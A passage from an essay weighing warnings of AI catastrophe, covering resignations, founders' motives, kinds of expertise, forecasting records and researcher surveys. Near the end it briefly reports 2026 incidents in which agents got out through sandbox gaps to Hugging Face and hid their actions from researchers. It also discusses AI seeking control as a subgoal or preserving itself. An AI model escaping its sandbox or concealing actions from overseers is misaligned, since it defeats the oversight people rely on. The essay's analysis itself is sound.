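| Have good grounds, and warn | 20 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Lack good grounds, and warn | 8 of 800 | 320 of 800 |
| Share of those warning who have good grounds | 20 of 28, or 71% | 120 of 440, or 27% |

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers more quickly. The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. For the leaver, the ratio is 10 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 10, which raises the odds to 2.5 and the probability to about 71 per cent. For the founder, the ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability to about 27 per cent.

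Founders with good grounds are six times as likely to warn as employees with good grounds, but a founder's warning is much weaker evidence because so many founders would warn without them. The result for departing employees is also quite sensitive to the assumed share of employees without good grounds who would resign and warn. If that share is 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the ratio falls to about 3.3 and the probability to 45 per cent. Nobody knows the real share, but it is presumably higher among people who joined a lab because they were already worried.

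The hypothesis here is only that the speaker has seen good grounds for alarm. Even if we were sure of that, we couldn't tell from what the speaker lost by speaking how likely a catastrophe is given those grounds.

### Why one resignation proves little

The 71 per cent applies to a leaver we picked in advance, such as an employee chosen at random last year who later resigned with a warning. It doesn't apply for newspaper readers, because they hear about whoever resigned and not about the employees who stayed.

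Suppose the labs employ 5,000 people in total and the other invented numbers stay the same. If no employee had seen good grounds for alarm, 1 per cent would still warn, giving journalists 50 resignations to report, or almost one a week. If all the employees had seen good grounds, there would be 500 resignations. If a fifth of them had, there would be 140 (100 from the 1,000 with good grounds and 40 from the other 4,000).

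At least one resignation is practically certain in every one of these cases, so learning that somebody has resigned and warned the public has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly one and should hardly change our view. It should change a lot if we learn that 500 people had done so when we would have expected 50 from a contented workforce. The useful evidence is the share of staff who warn, which a news report about one of them doesn't give.

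Even a proper count would need careful interpretation, because the 5,000 are not independent. They hear the same rumours and read each other's posts, so a single piece of frightening evidence could lead a hundred of them to resign in one week. The last section described a couple of dozen departures over two and a half years, and several of those people did not warn of catastrophe. That number is equally compatible with a workforce in which very few have seen anything alarming and one in which many have but most have decided to stay, which is what Coxon said of his colleagues.

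The July 2026 letter about pacing AI development is a better guide than resignations to what share of lab employees are worried, because so many of them signed it. But signing a letter alongside a thousand colleagues is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so more people would do it at any given level of worry. An anonymous survey asking every employee the same question would be better than either, because it would also count the people who are not worried.

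Selection bias is less of a problem for what a departing employee discloses. If one employee in 5,000 reports that a test was cut short, and the report can be checked, it doesn't matter how many others kept quiet.

### What the founders have said

Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The two helped found OpenAI that December.

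Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and by 2011 Legg was calling AI his top risk for the century. Dario Amodei's early writing dealt with smaller dangers. In 2016, while at Google, he and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses problems such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. By late 2023, two years after helping to found Anthropic, he was putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent.

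In May 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. Hassabis said that year that the world needed a body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

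The tone changed again in 2026. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Axios reports that Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. Altman, Amodei and Bengio addressed the UN Security Council that month. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked legislators for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause.

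### What the critics say the warnings are for

Critics who think these warnings serve the companies disagree about how.

Some critics say the warnings are advertising. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He was describing academics and journalists who accept a start-up's claims about its own power but describe the consequences as terrible instead of wonderful. Others have since applied the idea to the founders. They argue that if people believe later versions of a chatbot could end civilisation, they will also believe that the current one can do useful work for a company and that its maker is worth a great deal.

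Another accusation is that the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Kayser-Bril (2026) gives the fullest version in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. He begins with the American cigarette executives who met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Most industries copied them, he writes, but AI executives do something new, which is to "shift attention towards potential threats" instead of disputing present ones.

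Kayser-Bril gives several reasons for this view. In March 2023 some executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them kept to it, so perhaps they wanted something else. Politicians were then discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened profits. Talk of future danger made the present harms look small and let the companies present themselves as the only people who could control their creations. Kayser-Bril says Musk had used a similar tactic before, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warnings of extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later she was pushing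 to weaken the Act.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, makes almost the reverse accusation. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and Axios reports that he also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Regulatory capture happens when companies steer regulation to suit themselves, for instance towards rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot.

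Kayser-Bril thinks the founders warn to escape regulation, and Sacks thinks they warn to get it. Both could be right about different companies or different years. But if any policy a founder might favour counts as proof of a selfish motive, no evidence could disprove the accusation, and we learn nothing about the founder from it.

### Checking the accusations

Kayser-Bril's premise about the moratorium is weaker than it looks. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis never signed the moratorium letter, so they broke no promise by ignoring it. The signatories asked every lab to pause together, and a company can want that without wanting to pause alone while its rivals continue. Musk is harder to defend, because he signed the letter and registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month.

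The premise about the AI Act is also doubtful. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special duties for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The law the EU adopted in 2024 added them, with heavier duties for the most capable models. If the founders warned of future danger to protect themselves from the Act, they still ended up with more obligations than the draft had proposed. ChatGPT's success probably did more to bring about these added duties than anything the founders said.

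He points out that even the nuclear industry, which could hardly deny that accidents happen, always played down its risks. As he says, that makes the AI founders unusual. But it also suggests that telling people your product might kill them is bad for business, as does the fact that tobacco companies never did it.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct the complaint about distraction as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk brings in hype and investment, lets executives dominate the debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame the discussion around the future, and turns politicians' attention to future systems. The second is that talk with these effects distracts people from present harms.

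Risto Uuk and his co-authors accept that investment rose sharply, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that warnings caused this, and they think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worry at the same time. They add that more investment need not distract anyone, since it could also pay for work on present harms. On the executives' dominance, they note that academics and others with none of the executives' interests also signed the extinction statement. Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter. The point about ChatGPT is still persuasive, because anyone can compare the dates.

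The dates also make it less likely that the warnings began as advertising. When Musk gave his warnings in 2014 and Altman gave his in early 2015, neither had an AI product to sell. Altman apparently expressed the same worry in private as in public. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first, according to emails that came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. However, Musk was very rich and known to fear AI, and Altman wanted his money and the use of his name. Musk's lawyers have argued that Altman exploited that fear. Even without a product to sell, a warning could help to raise money and recruit researchers.

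The companies' lobbying requests are a better test, because lobbying costs money and the results bind them. TIME reported in June 2023 that while Altman was publicly calling for regulation, OpenAI had been asking EU officials to soften the AI Act, arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

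Sacks accuses Anthropic of trying to shut out rivals through regulation. That accusation fits OpenAI poorly, because OpenAI fought the regulation. Its record does fit a more cynical suspicion, that Altman wanted credit for asking for rules without having to live under them. His turn against licensing in 2025 fits that suspicion too, though he may have changed his mind.

Anthropic did back the rules, including California's 2025 transparency law, so Sacks has a better case there. But SB 1047 was written for developers who could spend $100 million on one model, and the heaviest duties in the 2025 law fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up escapes both. Such laws could still hurt a challenger just big enough to be covered, which would have to pay for the same paperwork with less income. Amodei's November plan is harder to judge. A waiting period would bind the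 leading companies, including Anthropic, but a government that could block training runs could also block those of companies trying to catch up. Whether the plan protected Anthropic would depend on details such as who has to wait and who appoints the evaluators.

Documents for investors reveal less than one might hope. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must describe the risks that could matter to a buyer, and buyers can sue if it leaves one out, so lawyers list everything they can think of. A mention of human extinction in a prospectus therefore protects the company from lawsuits and is hardly a statement against its interest. An omission would reveal more. If a founder told governments that AI might kill everyone but told shareholders only that it might damage the brand, one of the two audiences would be getting the wrong account. Alphabet's annual report for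 2018, published several years after Google bought DeepMind, described AI as raising ethical, technological and legal challenges that could hurt its brands. But Hassabis does not write Alphabet's reports, and a shareholder has little practical use for a warning about extinction. OpenAI, by contrast, has told investors that it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody knows what role money will play after AGI, a warning that also serves as an excellent sales pitch.

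The most common objection is that the founders would stop building AI if they believed their own warnings. They answer, as Altman did in 2015 and Anthropic does today, that somebody less careful would then build powerful AI first. This answer is coherent, but a founder who did not believe the warnings would say the same thing, so continued building is only weak evidence of insincerity. A founder's decision to give up something valuable would be more informative. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly from fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the market, so the decision probably cost Anthropic a great deal. In 2019 OpenAI had delayed the full version of GPT-2, a much weaker model, because people might misuse it, and many researchers called the delay a publicity stunt. The delay did bring OpenAI publicity, whereas Anthropic's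 restraint brought it almost none at the time, so Anthropic's restraint is better evidence of sincerity.

### Sincere and profitable at once

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how "bootleggers and Baptists" could support the same law. Both wanted shops to stop selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because they could then sell their own. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in June 2023, with worried researchers as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted regulation as the bootleggers.

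Yandle's two groups were different people, but one person can belong to both. A founder may worry about extinction and also notice that saying so in public helps with recruitment. Over time, that benefit may make him more comfortable believing in the danger. This would be a knowledge bias, in the terms of the river experiment. The founder would be telling the truth as he saw it, so no test of sincerity would detect the bias.

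For this reason, sincerity is the wrong thing to argue about. In the invented example, the founder's warning raised the probability of good grounds from 20 per cent to 27. A profitable warning is weak evidence of danger, and it would count against the danger only if founders were more likely to warn without good grounds than with them. If we swapped the two rates, so that 40 per cent of founders with good grounds warned and 60 per cent of those without did, the probability would fall to about 14 per cent. None of the evidence above comes close to showing that founders behave this way, though some critics write as if they do. It is reasonable to give a founder's warning a little weight and then look for stronger evidence.

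The Supreme Court's approach to confessions is also useful for judging Amodei's statements. His claim that the labs need outside evaluators with power over them deserves some credit, because such oversight would limit his own company. When he says that a general pause would be a mistake, he is defending his company's right to carry on. He may be correct, but his position gives us no extra reason to think so, and he has to support that claim with argument.

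### The accusation is also a claim

In constructionist sociology, an interest claim is an assertion that something is good or bad for a particular person or group. People make such claims about themselves ("this would hurt us") or others ("this would hurt them"). Founders at the Security Council mostly made them on behalf of others, in this case everyone.

An ordinary dispute shows how the two kinds mix. In 2014 the school board of Davenport, Iowa, decided to start lessons later, citing research that teenagers do better when they sleep longer. Because the schools shared buses, some young children would have started after nine o'clock. Parents petitioned against the change, saying that small children could not be left at home alone or travel safely in the winter dusk, and that families would have to pay for more childcare. The board gave way. The children's safety was a real concern, though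 a cynic could say that the parents raised it because it sounded better than money. Nobody could tell from the petition alone which of the two had made a given parent sign.

Someone who accuses a founder of warning for profit is also making an interest claim. They are claiming that the founder gains from the warning and gives it for that reason, and usually that we should therefore ignore it. We can often establish the gain by looking at what the founder owns and which rules would help them. The motive is much harder to establish, because nobody can read minds. Even a proven motive would not change the size of the danger, a point Howard Becker made about arguments in general.

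The tobacco companies' internal papers are an example of good evidence of a motive. Lawsuits and leaks eventually exposed them, including a 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson that contained the line "doubt is our product". An equivalent for AI would be a message in which an executive proposed talking about extinction in order to delay a law. Kayser-Bril offers no such evidence. He concedes that a secret agreement among the founders is unlikely, and thinks they more probably noticed that the story worked and pushed it. That is plausible, but he is inferring their motive from the fact that they benefited.

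The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist and speaks for an administration that opposes strict regulation. AlgorithmWatch campaigns about present harms and competes with warnings of extinction for the same officials' attention. If having an interest disqualified a speaker, we would have to dismiss these critics along with the founders, and Bengio too, whose laboratory raises money to work on the problem he warns about.

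How people judge a speaker's personal stake can depend on what they already think of the subject. *When research is me-search* (2021) reported an experiment in which participants read about a scientist, Dr Lohr, who studied veganism and either was or was not personally affected by it. On average, his personal stake made no difference to how much they trusted him. But participants who liked veganism trusted him more when he had a stake, and those who disliked it trusted him less. If the same holds for AI, readers who already fear it will take Amodei's position at Anthropic as a sign that he knows and cares about the subject, while readers who think the fear absurd will assume he is spreading it because of his position.

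## Whether building AI qualifies someone to judge its dangers

A speaker who gains nothing from a warning can still be wrong about the danger. The argument from eminence works only if the people who understand a technology best are also the best judges of its dangers, which is doubtful for many technologies. A brewer may know more about yeast than anyone else and still be a poor judge of how cheap beer will affect a town, because that depends on wages, policing and what people were drinking before.

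### What kind of expert a pioneer is

In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the skill needed to do original work in a field, from interactional expertise, enough command of the field's language to discuss the work with the people who do it. A book review in American Scientist names Collins himself as the prototype of an interactional expert. He studied physicists searching for gravitational waves and learned to discuss their subject well enough to pass for an expert, although he could not do their experiments or work through their mathematics.

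Collins and Evans tied expertise to a particular specialism, and thought that scientists speaking outside their own should carry no more weight than other citizens. They also thought that people with no qualifications could be experts, and gave the example of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion had contaminated the farmers' hills. Government scientists understood radiation, but the farmers knew how their sheep lived and where the rainwater ran. Good advice needed both kinds of knowledge, but the scientists were reluctant to learn from the farmers.

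A forecast of AI catastrophe draws on at least five skills:

- how models work: how networks learn, and what more data or computing power is likely to add
- how models behave: what finished systems do when people test them, attack them or give them long tasks
- security: how hard it is to break into a power grid or make a pathogen, and how quickly defenders respond
- institutions: what companies, armies and governments do when they are racing one another
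- forecasting: how to turn all this into probabilities that prove right about as often as they should.

A pioneer has contributory expertise in how models work. But Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, so engineers at the frontier labs know more than he does about the newest systems. Lab employees and outside testers do most of the research on how models behave. Yoshua Bengio has probably acquired interactional expertise in security and policy from the specialists who work on the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. Training a neural network does not teach anyone to forecast wars or elections.

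Collins and Evans also described "referred" expertise. Someone who has done original work in one science can manage a project in a related science better than an outsider could, because they know what such work involves. Hinton's career probably gives him something similar. He has seen a method fail for decades and then suddenly succeed, and most of a field be wrong about it. That is a good reason to listen when he says people underestimate what AI will be able to do, but it has little bearing on whether defenders could stop AI.

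Departing employees have a different mix of knowledge and gaps in expertise. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, separates what Jacob Coxon was in a position to know, such as what people at the labs were thinking, from what lay outside his expertise. Coxon's warning that humanity might not be here in five years goes well beyond what he learned there. Marcus also goes well beyond his own field, cognitive science, when he assures readers that they need not worry about that scenario.

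Probably nobody has contributory expertise in all five. A retired general may understand institutions but be unable to say whether a training method is likely to produce deceptive systems. The premise is therefore false if it means that pioneers are the best judges of the danger as a whole. A weaker version is still reasonable: forecasters who neither understand how models work nor ask someone who does are likely to go wrong.

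### Yann LeCun's dissent

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, qualified people's judgements of each expert's competence (including degrees and prizes), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

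Prizes cannot settle the disagreement about AI's dangers, because Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and rejects their conclusion. He worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, developed the networks that banks used to read handwritten cheques, and later became chief AI scientist at Meta. He left at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, having lost faith in large language models as a route to human-level intelligence while Meta was betting heavily on them. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun called Dario Amodei "deluded".

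LeCun argues that language models, which learn mainly from text, know what people have written about the world but haven't learned how it works, as a child does by dropping cups. He told a forum in Seoul on 12 October that, outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated, and that it is not clever enough to control humanity, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He thinks machines will need a new design that lets them predict what happens next in the physical world.

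Since nobody has built such machines yet, engineers can still decide how to make them safe. LeCun has proposed systems that pursue an objective within fixed constraints, so that a kitchen robot, for example, could not swing a knife while anyone stood near it. He sees no reason why intelligence should bring a desire to dominate. He also expects progress to be gradual and spread over many fields, which would let people find faults while the systems are still weak. He told the Seoul forum that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. His reasoning resembles the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which Swoboda and colleagues consider one of the three most popular objections to AI extinction risk.

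According to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026), LeCun attributed the incidents of 2026 to leaky sandboxes, meaning faults in the closed environments where companies run their agents. If that is the cause, the obvious remedy is to fix the faults. Someone who accepts this reasoning can know as much about neural networks as Hinton does and still not be alarmed about AI.

Hinton and Bengio first reply that a system could seek control as a subgoal, without any desire to dominate, if control would help it finish almost any task. Bengio no longer thinks that safety can wait until the technology arrives, as it did with aeroplanes. Engineers can study the wreckage of a crashed jet and build a better one, but people may not get another attempt if they lose control of a very capable AI. It also would not be enough for LeCun to build safe machines if somebody else built them without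 the constraints. A gap in the sandbox explains how OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they hid what they were doing from the researchers, which was what worried Hinton.

LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is the weakest point in his case, because those are the skills that help a system break into computers or design a better AI. His point about gradual progress is much stronger, because developers and outside researchers discovered the incidents of 2026 before anything like a catastrophe happened. But warnings only help if companies and governments act on them. Whether they will is a question about institutions, and none of the three prizewinners specializes in that subject.

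Laypeople can check some of these claims themselves. Alvin Goldman calls a statement exoteric if anybody can check it and esoteric if only experts can. Whether a language model can learn how the physical world works is esoteric, but whether a company has left a gap in its sandbox becomes exoteric once the company admits it. Where the arguments are esoteric, a layperson can still watch a debate and notice whether one side keeps answering objections that the other side cannot answer, though Goldman warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are. In June 2023 LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated AI risk with Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto. The audience moved a few points towards LeCun and Mitchell, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to their knowledge.

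People on both sides also have interests that could influence their judgment. Alvin Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised about a billion dollars, and investors will value it more highly if they think language models are a dead end. He was already dismissing the danger in 2019, long before AMI Labs existed, but he was then working for Meta, which had its own reasons to welcome that opinion. Bengio's laboratory raises money to reduce the danger he describes. Hinton, who is retired, has the least obvious stake.

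*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that checking up on the experts reliably gives an unsure layperson a better-justified judgement. In LeCun's case, the first four kinds of evidence do leave a layperson close to where they started, except that counting the experts who agree requires surveys of the wider field.

### Track records

Alvin Goldman argues that experts' track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess now may become checkable by anyone later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right evidently has some expertise.

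Hinton's best-known forecast was wrong. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. They used AI, but they also advised other doctors, talked to patients and carried out procedures. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

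The mistake fits the division of skills fairly well, since Hinton was largely right within his own subject, that networks would learn to read scans, but wrong about what hospitals would do with them. LeCun, by contrast, has erred within his own field by underestimating what models could do. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that no model trained on text alone, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. He had clearly expected less of them, though he could reply that a correct answer is not the same as understanding.

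One forecast per person is too few to rank individuals. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares groups over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks that anyone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

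Todd's most striking example comes from mathematics. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026. By September it was 94 per cent.

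Other checks found forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in one survey for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, against an actual figure of 40.7. The same people were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* examines the first AI Impacts survey, in which 352 researchers forecast 32 milestones in 2016, and concludes that by 2023 their overall expectations looked "just right". Experts seem to have forecast fairly well until progress sped up.

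Todd's comparison is some evidence that being close to the technology helps people predict its future capabilities. But part of company leaders' advantage comes from having seen unreleased models, and part comes from control over the outcome, since they decide how much to spend on the next ones. They still get dates wrong. AI Forecast Ledger records failed predictions by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about what AI would do in 2025, although it covers the most attention-getting predictions and had settled only five by August 2026.

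Predicting capabilities is also a different skill from predicting catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares to stay free to criticise the company, helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. This impressive record on the speed of AI is a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously when he says that very capable systems are near, but it has not tested his estimate of a 70 per cent chance that they will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

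People most want to know how likely an AI catastrophe is, but forecasters' track records help least with that question. Someone forecasting a benchmark score can extend a trend and check the result within months. There is no trend in AI catastrophes to extend, and a decade without one would not refute someone who had put the risk for that decade at 10 per cent. If a catastrophe did happen, there might be no survivors to check the forecasts.

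The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get round this in 2022 with a four-month tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast existential and catastrophic risks. The organisers rewarded them for persuading one another. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The two groups had exchanged millions of words but hardly changed each other's minds. The institute later checked the questions that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. It found no clear link between a person's accuracy on those questions and how worried they were about extinction.

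### What the wider field thinks

Several surveys show whether the famous voices are typical. AI Impacts has polled authors from the main AI conferences since 2016. Field (2025) tried to explain why experts disagree in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked researchers an open question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

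| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals | The probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad | Median of 5% |
| Field | 111 AI experts, mostly academics; 10% of those invited | Agreement with nine statements about AI risk | 77% agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% agree that such risks are overstated |
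| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers, in June and July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% name existential risk |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk, from September to November 2025 | How likely each of 24 risks is to cause each of five levels of harm within five years | 18 of the 24 have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe |

A journalist could use this table to report either that experts are terrified or that they hardly care. Much of the difference comes from the wording.

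The full AI Impacts question asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, and Field notes that about 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. AI Impacts asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was as a result of humans failing to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. Yet extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction through AI in general, which includes it. People often find a danger more plausible when they are told how it would happen.

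The same survey produced an even larger gap on timing. AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. When it asked when machines could do every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks. Forecasts that shift by 69 years with a change of wording are rough impressions, and the 5 per cent estimate is probably no more reliable.

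O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and for leaving no room for other concerns. Their own question avoids both faults, but it measures what worries researchers most rather than how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 10 per cent chance and online fraud is certain might well write "fraud". Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, though most insure against it.

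The 3 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team put 3.4 per cent under existential risk, 4.0 under alignment and control, 2.0 under advanced AI and 1.0 under human disempowerment. These total 10.4 per cent, about the same as malicious use, the largest single category at 10.6, though the true total is a little lower because some answers fell into several categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that more than 3 per cent worried about controlling future AI. She also says the answers were valuable for showing what researchers currently worry about, not for predicting what will happen. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the answers date from before that year's agent incidents.

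The Delphi study defined "catastrophic" to include more than a million deaths or financial losses of over $100 billion, a sum that Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005. This broad definition is why even false information got a 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Dangerous AI capabilities got the highest figure, 21.5 per cent, which fell to about 12 per cent if governments and companies took practical precautions. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold nearer 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. They also warn that their participants were risk specialists without proven records as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than most.

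According to the AI Impacts figures, the typical researcher considers extinction unlikely but far from negligible. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years is well above the median, though a large minority give similar estimates. LeCun's "zero concerns" is also unusual. These descriptions of the field are uncertain, because only about 8 per cent of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited took part, and about 10 per cent of those Field invited.

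Field attributes the disagreement to two broad views among experts. Some see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others see future AI as an agent that will try to preserve itself. Those who saw a tool tended to know less about safety research. Instrumental convergence is the technical name for Hinton's worry about subgoals, and 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. They may worry less because they don't know the argument, but they may also not have read about it because they already thought the danger was far-fetched. The safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. They made up only 9 per cent of the sample, around ten people, and most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field also belonged to.

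In Field's survey, 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was "too far away to be worth worrying about". The mathematics of 2026 has weakened that reason for calm, but it has not similarly tested the belief that people will be able to control such systems.

### When agreement counts

Alvin Goldman warns against simply counting the experts on each side. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, learning what the followers think adds nothing to what the guru has already said. He proves this with likelihood ratios. The combined ratio for two experts, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis H is

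When one AI builder believes a claim about AI's dangers and another agrees, the strength of their combined evidence is the product of two ratios. The first is the probability that the first builder would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would believe it if it were false. The second is the probability that the other builder would agree with the first if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would agree if it were false.

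Suppose we give H a 10 per cent chance, and X is three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes H raises our estimate to 25 per cent. If Y is just as reliable and reached the same view independently, the combined likelihood ratio is nine and the estimate rises to 50 per cent. If Y always agrees with X, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 25 per cent. The same is true if Y agrees with X 40 per cent of the time, whether X is right or wrong. If Y agrees 90 per cent of the time when X is right and 60 per cent when X is wrong, the estimate rises to about 33 per cent.

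The famous voices on AI are closely connected. Bengio and Hinton are old friends and share some of their arguments, Ilya Sutskever was Hinton's student, and Evan Hubinger, Joe Benton and Coxon all worked at Anthropic. Each of them may have thought hard about the danger, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who dismisses superintelligence as a science-fiction term, makes a harsher version of this point. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he says that young people at the AI companies live in a world where such conversations are common, and that many of them are not really engineers. The description doesn't fit Coxon, who studied mathematics and trained models, and it fits Hinton even less. Still, a person who hears the same fear at work, at home and at parties can easily mistake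 repetitions of one argument for separate arguments.

Jordan's career shows that shared teachers do not guarantee shared opinions. He studied under David Rumelhart, Hinton's co-author on the 1986 paper about backpropagation, and Bengio, as a young researcher, later worked with Jordan. LeCun is just as close to Hinton and Bengio. If everyone in this circle repeated what the others believed, Jordan and LeCun would be worried too. Bengio's agreement with Hinton therefore carries some independent weight, particularly because he had reasons to resist the conclusion and published his replies to objections. According to Goldman, someone who critically examines another person's reasons, and would have rejected them if they were bad, adds evidence by accepting them.

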